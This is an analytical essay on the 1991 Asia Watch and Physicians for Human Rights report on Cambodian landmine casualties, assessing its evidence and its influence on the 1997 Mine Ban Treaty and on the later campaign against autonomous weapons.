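# The Coward's War: the 1991 report on landmines in Cambodia and its use as a model for the campaign against autonomous weapons

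## What did The Coward's War find, and how was the evidence gathered?

*Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War* describes the harm that landmines did to Cambodians during two decades of war. It was published in September 1991 by Asia Watch, a New York human rights group that is now part of Human Rights Watch, and Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation that documents abuses with medical evidence. The two groups counted the people whom mines had maimed, argued that the armies laying them had broken the laws of war, and called for a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition, formed the next year to pursue one, and most of the world's states signed a treaty against antipersonnel mines in 1997. Several of the same people and organisations later founded a campaign against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further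 human intervention. They cite the landmine campaign as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends partly on what kind of evidence the 1991 report contained and how reliable that evidence is.

### The weapon and the country

An antipersonnel mine is an explosive device that goes off when a person is present, comes near or touches it. Blast mines usually go off under the pressure of a foot, and the explosion itself does the damage. Fragmentation mines usually have a tripwire, as a surgeon explains in POV's *The Horror of Landmines*. The Los Angeles Times' *Dangerous Ground* (1992) gave the specifications of some common models. The Soviet PMN is a plastic blast mine 4.4 inches across that can take off a leg. The Italian Valmara 69 bursts into more than 1,000 metal splinters and can kill people at least 82 feet away.

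James Cobey, an orthopaedic surgeon who co-wrote the 1991 report, recalls in Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet* that he has had to remove toe bones from patients' eyes because the blast had turned the foot into shrapnel. Many victims live to reach a surgeon, partly by design. The main purpose of an antipersonnel mine is to maim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debris of War*, because wounded soldiers need care and so weaken their unit's ability to fight. Mines therefore leave many survivors with conspicuous injuries, whom researchers can find and count.

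Cambodia had a great many landmines. In the 1980s a Vietnamese-backed government in Phnom Penh was fighting the Khmer Rouge, the followers of Prince Norodom Sihanouk, and the Khmer People's National Liberation Front. All four sides laid mines. The government's largest effort was the K5 belt, built in the mid-1980s to keep insurgents out of the country. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Action*, the belt was 1,046 kilometres long and reportedly had up to 2,400 mines per kilometre. As the resistance grew, government troops mined villages, bridges, culverts, roads and railways further inside the country, while guerrillas laid their own mines as they retreated. The government laid a last round when some 200,000 Vietnamese soldiers went home, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Mines on the map, and money in the bank*. By early 1991 the entire population of Rattanak Mondul, a northwestern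 district of 14,500 people, had fled, and mines and unexploded ordnance had made 65 percent of its farmland unusable, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Powerful portrait of mines misery*.

Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*, the organisation's account of events there in 1991, reports that over twenty years the warring parties neither recorded nor posted notices of where they laid mines, and often left them in the ground when the fighting moved on. The problem became urgent with the ceasefire of 1 May 1991 and the settlement the four parties signed in Paris on 23 October. About 350,000 refugees in camps along the Thai border could now expect to go home, and their route led through the northwest, where the mines were most concentrated.

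The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already restricted landmines. It consists of a general agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, and its members make decisions by consensus. Its original landmine protocol, which came into force in 1983, prohibited mines in towns and villages where no conventional fighting was going on and required warring states to record their minefields. It also outlawed laying mines where the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage". The Los Angeles Times pointed out that this left a great deal to the officer in charge, who could always say he was targeting soldiers and armoured cars. By the spring of 1993 only 53 states had signed the convention. The protocol also did not apply to internal wars, so it would have had little force in Cambodia even if all those states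 had obeyed it.

### Six weeks in 1991

The investigation began in March 1991, when Eric Stover, then a consultant for Human Rights Watch, went to Cobey's office to recruit him for a six-week trip to Cambodia. Stover wanted someone trained in epidemiology, as Cobey was, and had already asked the office staff to clear the surgeon's schedule. They left a few days later. The third member of the team was Rae McGrath, the founder of the Mines Advisory Group, a mine-clearance charity. Cobey's interview mistakenly describes McGrath as a US Army engineer. He is British and served for eighteen years in the British Army's Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers.

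The team had a human rights investigator, a doctor who could gather statistics and an engineer who knew mines. Their aims differed a little. "Eric, of course, wanted testimony, but I wanted the numbers," Cobey told Physicians for Human Rights.

To measure the number of mine injuries, Cobey drew up a questionnaire and the team visited hospitals run by the government, charities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Cobey checked about two years of surgical logbooks to see how many injuries came from mines, and he talked to the nurses. The team then estimated the number of hospitals in Cambodia and the country's population, and used these estimates to scale up its findings to the whole country.

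The method is appealing largely because it uses hospital logbooks. Surgical staff kept them to run the hospital, before anyone had proposed a ban, so a defence ministry could not easily dismiss them as propaganda. The figures scaled up from the logbooks are easier to dispute, because every step relies on an estimate.

To gather testimony, the team travelled along the Thai border and inside Cambodia and interviewed soldiers, doctors, relief workers and mine victims. Human Rights Watch dates this work to April. The team learned who had laid the mines, whether they had marked them, and what the victims had been doing when they were hurt, details that logbooks rarely contain.

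According to figures from The Coward's War reported by the Los Angeles Times in 1992, Cambodia had 30,000 amputees, and another 5,000 to 6,000 lived in the border camps. In 1990 alone, at least 6,000 Cambodians had lost limbs to mines, and almost as many had died from loss of blood. Human Rights Watch attributed many of these deaths to a lack of transport or nearby medical care. Most of the casualties were civilians, typically peasants who had gone out to gather firewood, harvest rice, herd animals or fish.

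Stover, Cobey and McGrath also suggested that the conflict in Cambodia "may be the first war in history" in which mines had claimed more victims than any other weapon. In *Cambodia*, a later summary of its work there, Physicians for Human Rights changed "may be" to "was".

### One in 236

The figure that people remember is one Cambodian in every 236, but accounts differ on what it counts. Cobey describes it as the share of people who had "stepped on a landmine and wound up in a hospital", which would include patients who kept their limbs. But Asia Watch's *Political Control, Human Rights, and the UN Mission in Cambodia* (1992), which cites *The Coward's War* on the country's rate of amputees, describes mines as "claiming limbs from one out of every 236 Cambodians".

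The arithmetic supports Asia Watch's version. The upper estimate for amputees inside the country and in the camps together is 36,000, and multiplying that by 236 gives 8,496,000, close to the usual estimates of Cambodia's population at the time. Using only the 30,000 amputees inside the country gives about 7.1 million, which is too low. The ratio therefore almost certainly compares all living Cambodian amputees, including refugees, with the whole population. Cobey was speaking some 26 years later and may just have been describing where his data came from.

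On this reading, though, the logbooks can't account for the whole total. They cover two years of new injuries, which at the 1990 rate makes about 12,000 amputations, a third of the 36,000. To estimate how many people were living with an amputation, the team must have had another source for the earlier years or made an assumption about them, and Cobey's description of the calculation doesn't include this step. The total is not absurd, since it equals six years of amputations at the 1990 rate and the war had gone on for much longer.

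Later sources can easily misreport figures like these. *Change in Quality of Life after Rehabilitation in Cambodia* (Song and Pheng, 2026) cites an incidence of up to 390.63 amputations per 100,000 people per year for 1996. That rate would mean about 39,000 new amputees a year in a population of ten million, several times the toll in 1990, when the war was still going on. The rate equals one in 256, and someone probably mistook the proportion of Cambodians living with an amputation for the proportion who lost a limb each year.

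### Could the count be wrong?

A common criticism of hospital records is that they miss people. According to *Pattern of blast injuries*, a systematic review, most studies of mine injuries use retrospective hospital data, so deaths on the way to hospital may never be counted. The data also miss people with minor wounds who cannot afford treatment, and researchers often leave out patients who discharge themselves. SEAsite's *Landmines in Cambodia*, a teaching resource from about a decade after *The Coward's War*, reports some 40,000 living amputees in Cambodia and estimates that at least as many victims died in remote areas before reaching care, before anyone found them, or from infection.

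All this makes the ratio a poor measure of total harm, and Physicians for Human Rights is right to stress that it leaves out people who never reached a hospital. This matters much less if the ratio is used to count living amputees, because it should exclude people who bled to death before reaching a hospital, and few people survive losing a leg to a mine without seeing a surgeon.

Overcounting is a greater concern. Doctors told the Los Angeles Times that a survivor typically needs four operations. In Cambodia, infections often sent amputees back for more surgery. A surgical logbook lists operations, so anyone who counted entries without matching names could count one person several times. Cobey does not mention in the interview whether he corrected for this.

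Scaling up from a sample of hospitals to the whole country could also have introduced error, because Cambodia's mines are very unevenly distributed. According to Landmine Monitor, 21 northwestern districts accounted for more than 90 percent of casualties in the three years to 2009, and maps from the 1990s showed the east of the country barely touched. In a hypothetical country with forty hospitals, ten of which treat all the mine injuries, a team that visited eight of those ten and multiplied their average by forty would overstate the total fourfold. A careful epidemiologist would weight the hospitals by region, and Cobey may well have done so, but his short description covers only the number of hospitals and the size of the population.

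Later records appear to undercut the 1991 estimate. *Learning about the changing needs for prosthetics service provision* (Dickinson, Gates and colleagues, 2022) cites a recorded toll from mines and other leftover explosives of 19,779 killed and 45,144 injured between 1979 and 2021. Of the injured, 9,067 were amputees. By 2025 that figure had risen to 9,101, according to Song and Pheng. In more than four decades, Cambodia has recorded about a quarter of the amputees that Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights believed were alive in 1991. Failing to correct for repeat operations could produce a gap of about that size.

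But the official record is plainly too low, judging by data in the same paper. Dickinson and colleagues analysed the patient files of three prosthetics clinics that one charity runs in Phnom Penh, Kampong Som and Kampong Chhnang. None of the three is in the northwest, yet they alone had 4,033 clients who had lost a limb to a weapon injury, equal to 44 percent of the recorded national total. Another 1,900 clients had no cause on file. If weapons account for the same share of them as of the rest (77 percent), the clinics' total rises to about 5,500.

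If all eleven of Cambodia's rehabilitation centres had similar caseloads, they would have seen around 20,000 people with such injuries. This estimate is crude because the clinics' category includes injuries from gunshots and grenades as well as mines, and people injured after 1991. On the other hand, the files leave out anyone who died before the earliest recorded appointment, in December 1992, and anyone who never sought an artificial leg. The true number of mine amputees in 1991 was probably in the tens of thousands, as the report said, and quite possibly some way below 36,000.

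Asking households is a better test than relying on hospital records. *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995) surveyed households in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique between May 1994 and March 1995. In each of 206 communities, 38 of them Cambodian, interviewers went door to door through neighbouring households until they reached their quota. They asked about deaths and injuries, and also about livestock, farmland, food and debts. The survey covered 174,489 people in 32,904 households. About 6 percent of the households reported a mine victim. There were 2,100 victims in all, and one in three had died in the blast and so could not appear in a surgeon's logbook.

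The survey's Cambodian data allow a rough check of the 1991 ratio of one amputee in every 236 people. Its figures on medical debt cover 302 Cambodian victims in a sample of 6,090 households. At 5.3 people per household, the average across the four countries, that is about one victim in every 107 people. This count includes people who kept their limbs and four more years of injuries, so the 1991 ratio looks plausible.

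The comparison doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Andersson and colleagues warn against treating their samples as a complete national picture, and the Khmer Rouge launched an offensive during the Cambodian fieldwork. The survey was also not wholly independent of the campaign. Its funders included the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, a founding member of the ICBL, and the paper ends with a call for a total ban.

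The household survey also helps explain the claim that almost as many Cambodians died from mines in 1990 as lost limbs, which seems too high given a death rate of one in three. The death rate is a share of all victims, including survivors who kept their limbs, whereas the claim compares the dead only with amputees. If a third of all victims die and about half of the survivors lose a limb, there are as many dead as amputees.

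The survey's findings match the 1991 interviews on the point that mattered most for the argument over a ban. Outside Bosnia, where more than half the incidents came from military activity, people most often encountered mines while farming or herding. In Cambodia, walking to the fields or between villages was among the riskiest things a person could do. Among the Cambodian victims, 61 percent had gone into debt to pay for treatment. Mines had forced 22 percent of the households to leave their homes. Without mines, the Cambodian communities could have farmed more than twice as much land.

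### From the count to a ban

The CCW's landmine protocol did not cover civil wars, so Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights could not simply accuse the Cambodian factions of violating it. *The Coward's War* relied instead on customary law, which binds the parties to a war whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to the summary by its publisher, Human Rights Watch, the report found that the use of mines in Cambodia violated important principles of that law, including the duty of warring parties to minimise harm to civilians. This finding rested on the mission's evidence that most of the victims were civilians and that the armies had kept no records, posted no warnings and abandoned their mines when a front moved. The report also concluded, according to the same summary, that the landmine protocol had failed to do enough to prevent civilian suffering.

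This finding condemns the way four armies used mines, which is not enough to justify a ban. A general could accept it and conclude that soldiers should map and mark their minefields properly. The case for a ban also requires the claim that the weapon itself is the problem. Kenneth Roth, the deputy director of Human Rights Watch, took that position in 1992, when he hoped to show that mines were "as inherently indiscriminate as chemical and biological weapons". Many informed people disagreed. Colin Mitchell, a former British colonel whose charity, the Halo Trust, cleared mines, told the Los Angeles Times that "a land mine is a very cheap soldier" and that anyone defending an area needs them. Others wanted to keep mines but make them deactivate or self-destruct after a time.

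Strong evidence from Cambodia suggests that better marking would not have been enough, though it appeared only in the following year's report. In it, Asia Watch cites an international agency's finding that four fifths of the injured had known at the time that they were in a minefield. They had gone in anyway for water, firewood and thatch, so signs would have done little to stop them. Self-deactivating mines would have addressed this problem better, at least for mines not yet laid, and the casualty figures alone could not rule out that solution.

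The Coward's War made both local and worldwide recommendations. For Cambodia, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights urged a mine-clearance programme before displaced people returned home. Human Rights Watch added that the main suppliers of the mines, which it named as the United States, Vietnam, the Soviet Union and China, had a particular responsibility to help clear them.

Outside Cambodia, The Coward's War called for a ban on landmines, which Physicians for Human Rights describes as the first call for a comprehensive ban. The scope of that ban is less clear. The organisation's abstract refers to landmines in general, with no exception for anti-vehicle mines, while Human Rights Watch's summary discusses antipersonnel mines. Neither specifies whether the ban would cover manufacture, stockpiling and trade as well as use. By June 1992, Human Rights Watch was calling for a new treaty that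 would unconditionally ban all use of landmines. The treaty that states signed in 1997 prohibited the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, but did not cover anti-vehicle mines.

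## How much did the report contribute to the landmine ban?

*The Coward's War* had its first political effect within weeks. In September 1991, members of Cambodia's Supreme National Council, which included all four warring parties, received copies of the report while meeting in New York during the UN General Assembly. According to Human Rights Watch, the council's chairman, Prince Sihanouk, then added a call for a worldwide ban on mines to the prepared text of his 26 September speech. He also told his followers in the border camps not to go home until someone had dealt with the mines.

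Human Rights Watch was describing its own success, but the claim is so specific that it would have been easy to disprove if it were false. Sihanouk was also unlikely to take up the cause unprompted, since his own army had laid mines.

Sihanouk's speech was little remembered, though. The treaty's secretariat, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, credits President Bill Clinton with the first call for a ban by a major world leader, in a speech to the General Assembly in 1994 (*Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing*, 2017). The political scientist Kenneth Rutherford also credits Clinton in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Sihanouk had called for a ban three years earlier, and Clinton spoke only of the "eventual elimination" of mines.

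Human Rights Watch also reports that the publicity helped to bring more American money for mine clearance. That is plausible, but the peace settlement would also have encouraged this funding. The United States tied its Cambodian aid to progress in the talks, and the refugees' return made clearance urgent. It was also starting such work elsewhere. According to a chronology from the State Department's International Information Programs, American demining programmes in Cambodia, Kuwait and Somalia all began in 1991. The report may have directed some of the money towards mines, but the settlement more likely explains why the money was available.

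### Six organisations and a joint call

The report's larger contribution was to the coalition that formed the next year. In October 1992 six organisations launched the ICBL with a joint call to ban antipersonnel mines. They were Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and the American groups Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, who became the campaign's coordinator, recalls in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that the six demanded an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of the mines, and more money for clearing them and helping victims.

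Half of these founders helped produce *The Coward's War*: its two publishers and McGrath's Mines Advisory Group. The other three had their own reasons to join. Handicap International began in 1982 by fitting artificial limbs to mine amputees on the Thai-Cambodian border, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *For a mine-free world* (2022), so it knew about mine injuries well before the report. Rutherford traces the coalition to a 1991 decision by the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International.

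The ICBL had no central office. Its members agreed on plans at regular meetings, and each then did whatever suited its mandate and its country's politics. In the early years the coalition relied on telephones and fax machines, and it dealt with governments mostly face to face. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, argues that email was less important to the coalition than is popularly believed. The campaign also gave the press a "good guy" list of supportive governments, which put pressure on the others.

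The campaign soon had evidence from beyond Cambodia. In 1993 the two publishers of *The Coward's War* brought out a far larger study, *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*, with 356 pages of text and 154 of appendices. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, it contained the first in-depth research into the worldwide production and trade of antipersonnel mines, based partly on US government documents the researchers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It also had case studies of seven affected countries.

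Both additions filled gaps in the argument. With evidence from Cambodia alone, critics could blame the harm on four undisciplined armies, but that reply is weaker if mines do similar harm in seven countries. The research on production suited a coalition whose early members worked mostly in countries that made mines and could press those countries' governments.

### The route to Ottawa

Governments began by restricting exports. In October 1992 the United States halted its exports of antipersonnel mines for a year, and the following year the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the measure. Its sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, worked closely with Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Leahy had taken up the cause after meeting children disabled by mines in Central America, so this early success, which other states copied, began with concern for victims outside Cambodia. Belgium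 went further in March 1995 and became the first state to ban the weapon by law.

Campaigners also tried to work through the CCW. France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the convention, and in May 1996 the convention's members tightened its landmine protocol but left antipersonnel mines legal. A single member could block a ban under the consensus rule, and Russia, India, China and the United States all said they still needed mines to protect borders.

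As the review ended, Canada offered to host the governments that wanted a ban. Seventy-five states took part in the Ottawa conference that October, and fifty of them agreed to seek a treaty as soon as possible. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited everyone to return in a year to sign one. Williams recalls that even the governments in favour were "horrified", but they had just publicly declared that they wanted a ban, so it was awkward to refuse.

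Austria drafted the treaty. By June 1997, 97 states had signed a declaration in Brussels committing themselves to negotiate, and in September they settled the treaty in Oslo in under three weeks. The United States demanded a package of changes, including an exception for Korea and a different definition of an antipersonnel mine, but the other states refused. Because the Oslo talks did not require consensus, the United States could stay out of the treaty but could not block it. Williams notes that the final text was stronger than the draft, perhaps a first for such negotiations.

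In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which came into force on 1 March 1999. It gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields. The 1991 report had little direct influence on the final negotiations. The delegates in 1997 already accepted that mines maimed farmers, and were arguing over mines in Korea, definitions and how to verify compliance.

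### Was it the first call for a ban?

The report gets most credit from the people closest to it. The claim that it was first comes from Physicians for Human Rights, one of its publishers, in *Ridding the World of a Deadly Scourge*. The US National Library of Medicine, in an exhibition to which Physicians for Human Rights lent photographs, says the six founders launched the ICBL "in response to the report". Elsewhere in the exhibition, the library attributes the launch to "growing evidence" about mines, a much weaker claim. The Implementation Support Unit, which has less of a stake, calls the report "pivotal".

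Williams's 1999 article does not mention The Coward's War. She credits the end of the Cold War, which let people look at how wars had been fought, and the field experience of many organisations, which gave the campaign its authority. She also credits the coalition's loose structure, the governments that were willing to act, and a negotiation that did not require consensus. The omission is only weak evidence that the report contributed little. As coordinator of a coalition with more than 1,200 members, Williams had good reason not to single out a publication by two of them, and she was writing about how campaigns win rather than how this one began.

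If the coalition was a response to the report, its founders should not have been planning a ban before the report appeared in September 1991. The campaign's history on the Nobel Prize website, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, says that several organisations and individuals began discussing a coordinated effort "simultaneously" in 1991. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) puts the first discussions around the beginning of 1991, but its dating is loose, because it also links them to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which came in December. According to Williams, the organisations came together in late 1991 and early 1992. So some of the discussion probably came before the report, and most of the organising came after it.

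The claim to be first is harder to defend. In the 1970s, the International Committee of the Red Cross pressed governments to restrict or eliminate especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, including mines, but found little support for a ban. According to Rutherford, the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children called for a ban in testimony to the US Senate in January 1991, eight months before *The Coward's War*. His source is a history of the campaign by Williams and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. The account is more believable because Goose had no obvious motive to credit another organisation.

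The Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children was more modest in *Cambodia On The Brink* (1991), the account it wrote that month of its visit in the first week of January. The account condemns antipersonnel mines and asks the parties to the Cambodian war to stop laying them and help remove them, but it does not ask the rest of the world to do anything about the weapon. Either the testimony went further than the written account, or later writers have made the testimony sound more sweeping than it was. Physicians for Human Rights can still claim the first *comprehensive* ban call, but that claim depends heavily on the word "comprehensive".

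The evidence was not entirely new either. *Cambodia On The Brink* reported that at least 600 Cambodians a month were losing an arm or a leg, slightly more than *The Coward's War* found for 1990. But a few pages later the commission gave 600 as the lowest estimate of all mine casualties, and it did not explain where either figure came from.

The Red Cross had much better data on the injuries Cobey described. It studied mine injuries from two wars rather than one, which its hospitals on the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders had treated in 1989 and 1990. It found that these patients needed far more operations and longer hospital stays than people wounded by most other weapons. Another Red Cross study found that 100 mine injuries required 103.2 units of blood, compared with 44.9 for 100 war wounds of all kinds.

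The best argument against treating the 1991 count as indispensable is that campaigners could have cited the findings of Red Cross surgeons instead. But the president of the Red Cross did not call for a total ban until February 1994, so good data did not lead by itself to a demand for a ban, even inside the organisation that had collected it. Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights put a national casualty estimate and a demand for a ban in the same document, and Human Rights Watch had it distributed in several languages. The report contributed more by combining the estimate and the demand than by being first with either.

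### From a military question to a humanitarian one

Scholars of the campaign have mostly asked how private organisations could change policy on a weapon. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price (1998) treats landmines as a hard case, because researchers had mainly studied campaigners' influence on matters outside security. He argues that the campaigners taught states what their security interests were, whereas earlier work had assumed that states decide this for themselves.

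Rutherford argues that campaigners first had to persuade governments that mines were an important problem, and then that they were a humanitarian problem rather than a military one. As long as governments saw mines as a military question, defence ministries decided policy. Once people saw them as a humanitarian problem, doctors, refugee workers and survivors could speak with authority, and the ministries no longer decided the matter alone. Rutherford has a personal stake in this history, having survived a landmine explosion, testified to the Senate in 1994 and co-founded a survivors' organisation that joined the campaign.

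The change also mattered legally. Campaigners argued that mines were indiscriminate, but Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that no shell, bomb or missile could tell a child from a soldier either. The campaigners' proportionality argument was harder to rebut. They weighed civilian harm against military advantage for the weapon as a whole instead of for one minefield at a time.

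The argument that the human cost of mines outweighs their military value requires evidence of both. The 1991 mission had counted casualties but had not measured how useful mines are to armies. The Red Cross commissioned a study of that question from a British brigadier, Patrick Blagden. He and the other officers who worked on its conclusion found that the human cost far outweighed the mines' limited military value. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, backed a ban in a full-page letter in the *New York Times*. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had strongly influenced his country's decision to ban mines.

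Governments that opposed the ban did not seriously dispute the humanitarian case. They expressed sympathy for the victims while defending the weapon, which was hard to do on television beside someone who had lost a leg. Rutherford thinks this made their position incoherent. That is a little unfair, since a government can consistently regret a weapon's effects and believe it needs the weapon.

Some of the numbers that drew attention to the campaign were badly wrong. The first estimate for Afghanistan was 35 million mines. The later figure of 10 million would still have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. Early estimates put Iraq's mines in the Gulf War at 9 million, but a survey afterwards found about 1.7 million. Rutherford criticises these figures, yet he repeats the claims that mines kill more than 24,000 people a year and that they kill or maim more than 26,000.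 Both can be true only if almost every victim dies, but most survive. Hardly anyone challenged such statistics until the months before the signing, when it was too late to matter.

The Cambodian count seems more accurate than those estimates. A study in 1998–99 found that 24,000 Cambodians had survived mine injuries, a third fewer than the 1991 upper estimate of 36,000 amputees, whereas the Gulf War figure was more than five times too high. Rutherford cites the 1991 amputee figures from an article that Stover co-wrote for *New Scientist* that October, so the report's evidence circulated without its title. But governments and reporters repeated the wild estimates as readily as the sound ones, which makes it harder to credit the ban to careful counting.

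More sceptical scholars argue that states signed because they had to give up little. By Rutherford's figures, 71 percent of Middle Eastern states opposed the treaty, compared with less than 7 percent in the Americas, where few countries feared invasion. Public support wasn't enough to make governments sign. In a 1996 Gallup poll, 83 percent of Russians and 82 percent of Indians wanted their country to sign a ban, but neither government signed.

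Strategic interest explains this pattern well, but it does not explain why there was a ban to sign. Mines were just as destructive in the 1980s, in Afghanistan as well as Cambodia, and governments took no comparable action. Britain opposed a ban in 1996 and supported one in 1997, although its borders had become no safer. The change followed a Labour election victory and the publicity that Diana, Princess of Wales, brought to the issue by visiting mine victims in Angola.

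The end of the Cold War helped open countries that relief workers and investigators had been unable to reach, and *The Coward's War* came out of that new access. The coalition would probably have formed without the report, since many groups were already moving in that direction, but perhaps later and with weaker evidence from Cambodia.

### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty has 162 members, the same number as on its twentieth anniversary in 2017. The most important military powers remain outside it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign in 1997 (Cameron, Lawson and Tomlin, *To Walk Without Fear*, 1998) and have not joined since.

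Until recently no member had left the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw, citing regional security. The Mines Advisory Group's notice *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that all five withdrawals have taken effect, and that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined. Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this. Russia has laid mines widely in its invasion of Ukraine, and the ICBL's annual survey, Landmine Monitor, found that Ukraine had used them too, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. The withdrawals fit the sceptics' view rather well, because these states gave up mines when the risk of invasion seemed remote and wanted them back once that changed.

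Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) lists at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. The other 44 were presumably people whose survival could not be established. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians. Myanmar, where both the army and the militias fighting it use mines, had the most casualties, with 1,891. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines.

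Syria had the second-highest number of casualties, at 1,602. This was an increase of more than half, largely because civilians were returning home after the Assad government fell. In 1991, Asia Watch had feared that the same would happen to Cambodia's refugees when they returned.

The worldwide total is roughly a quarter of the 26,000 casualties a year that campaigners cited in the 1990s. The real fall may be smaller or larger, because the old figure was a rough estimate and the new one counts only recorded casualties.

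## How did the campaign against autonomous weapons use the landmine example?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves, unlike most armed drones of the early 2010s, whose remote operators chose the target and decided when to fire. Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, explained the difference in Global Issues' *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, published in April 2013, a few days before a campaign to ban autonomous weapons began. Governments took another thirteen years to agree on a definition of their own. The 128 members of the CCW did so in September 2026, according to Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

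### Old campaigners, new partners

In October 2012, seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now known as Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *Our first year of campaigning* lists them as Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

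Several of the people involved had worked on landmines. Goose also chaired the ICBL, which by then had merged with a similar coalition against cluster munitions. Its vice-chair, Paul Hannon, the head of Mines Action Canada, became treasurer of the new campaign. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had helped Jody Williams run the ICBL in the 1990s. Williams had co-founded the Nobel Women's Initiative.

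However, Human Rights Watch was the only one of the ICBL's six founding organisations among the seven. Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group, which had supplied the doctor and the engineer for the 1991 mission, were not included. The new partners included Pugwash, which brings together scientists and policymakers against nuclear weapons, and the robot arms control committee, which specialists had set up in 2009. That made sense because, as far as the campaigners knew, nobody had yet used autonomous weapons, so there were no patients to examine or minefields to clear.

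The two campaigns also began in a different order.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Report calling for a ban | September 1991 | November 2012 |
| Coalition | October 1992 | Agreed October 2012, launched April 2013 |
| Push for CCW action | France asks for a review in 1993 | Members agree to hold talks in November 2013 |
| CCW review falls short | May 1996 | December 2021 and November 2026 |
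| Treaty | Signed December 1997 | None |

*The Coward's War* came out thirteen months before the ICBL's launch. Human Rights Watch published its report on autonomous weapons, *Losing Humanity*, a month after the New York meeting, when the campaign against them already had a steering committee. The dates exaggerate the difference a little, since Human Rights Watch must have been writing the report well before that meeting. Still, the coalition was not a response to the report, which set out the reasons for acting after the founders had already decided to act.

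### Evidence without casualties

Human Rights Watch wrote *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The 50-page report called for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Because no one could yet count the victims, the report had to show that the weapons were coming and would be unacceptable.

For the first part, it used military planning documents, including a US Air Force plan extending to 2047, and existing weapons that seemed to be precursors. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome detect incoming missiles or rockets and leave a human supervisor very little time to intervene. South Korea had put sentry robots on its border with the North. Human Rights Watch thought armies could deploy fully autonomous weapons within a couple of decades.

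The second part of the argument was legal. The laws of war require a soldier to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. *Losing Humanity* argued that machines would fail both tests because they lack human judgement. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person might understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed figures and someone running towards it.

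The report also raised the question of who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. A commander might not have foreseen what the machine would do, a programmer might not have intended it, and punishing a robot would serve no purpose.

This evidence is much harder to test than a casualty count. Other researchers could check the Cambodian figures against household surveys and clinic files, and the 1991 ratio held up fairly well. But nobody in 2012 could check how well a future machine would recognise a civilian. Armies sometimes abandon plans, and a gun that shoots down missiles may never develop into one that targets people. The mother and her children are also hypothetical, whereas the farmers in *The Coward's War* were real people who had lost legs.

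The accountability argument is the strongest of these because it applies even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. It would still be unclear who was responsible for the mistakes the weapon did make. Events have also supported the forecast. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to choose and strike targets had already been used on a limited scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

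Governments took up the subject despite the lack of casualties. In May 2013 twenty of them spoke about it at the UN Human Rights Council. Only Britain openly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was enough. That November, a year after *Losing Humanity*, the CCW's 117 members agreed to hold formal discussions. Stop Killer Robots called this its most significant milestone to date, while admitting that the mandate, for a four-day meeting of experts, looked "underwhelming and unambitious" on paper. Governments could agree to such a meeting without believing that the weapons needed a ban, or even that they were likely to exist.

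### What did campaigners take from the landmine case?

The campaign against autonomous weapons borrowed most directly from how the landmine campaign was organised. Goose told Global Issues that he expected it to work "in a similar fashion" to the ICBL and the coalition against cluster munitions. The new campaign grew in much the same way, reaching 48 organisations in 23 countries by late 2013. It also tracks which governments support a treaty, as the ICBL did with its "good guy" list.

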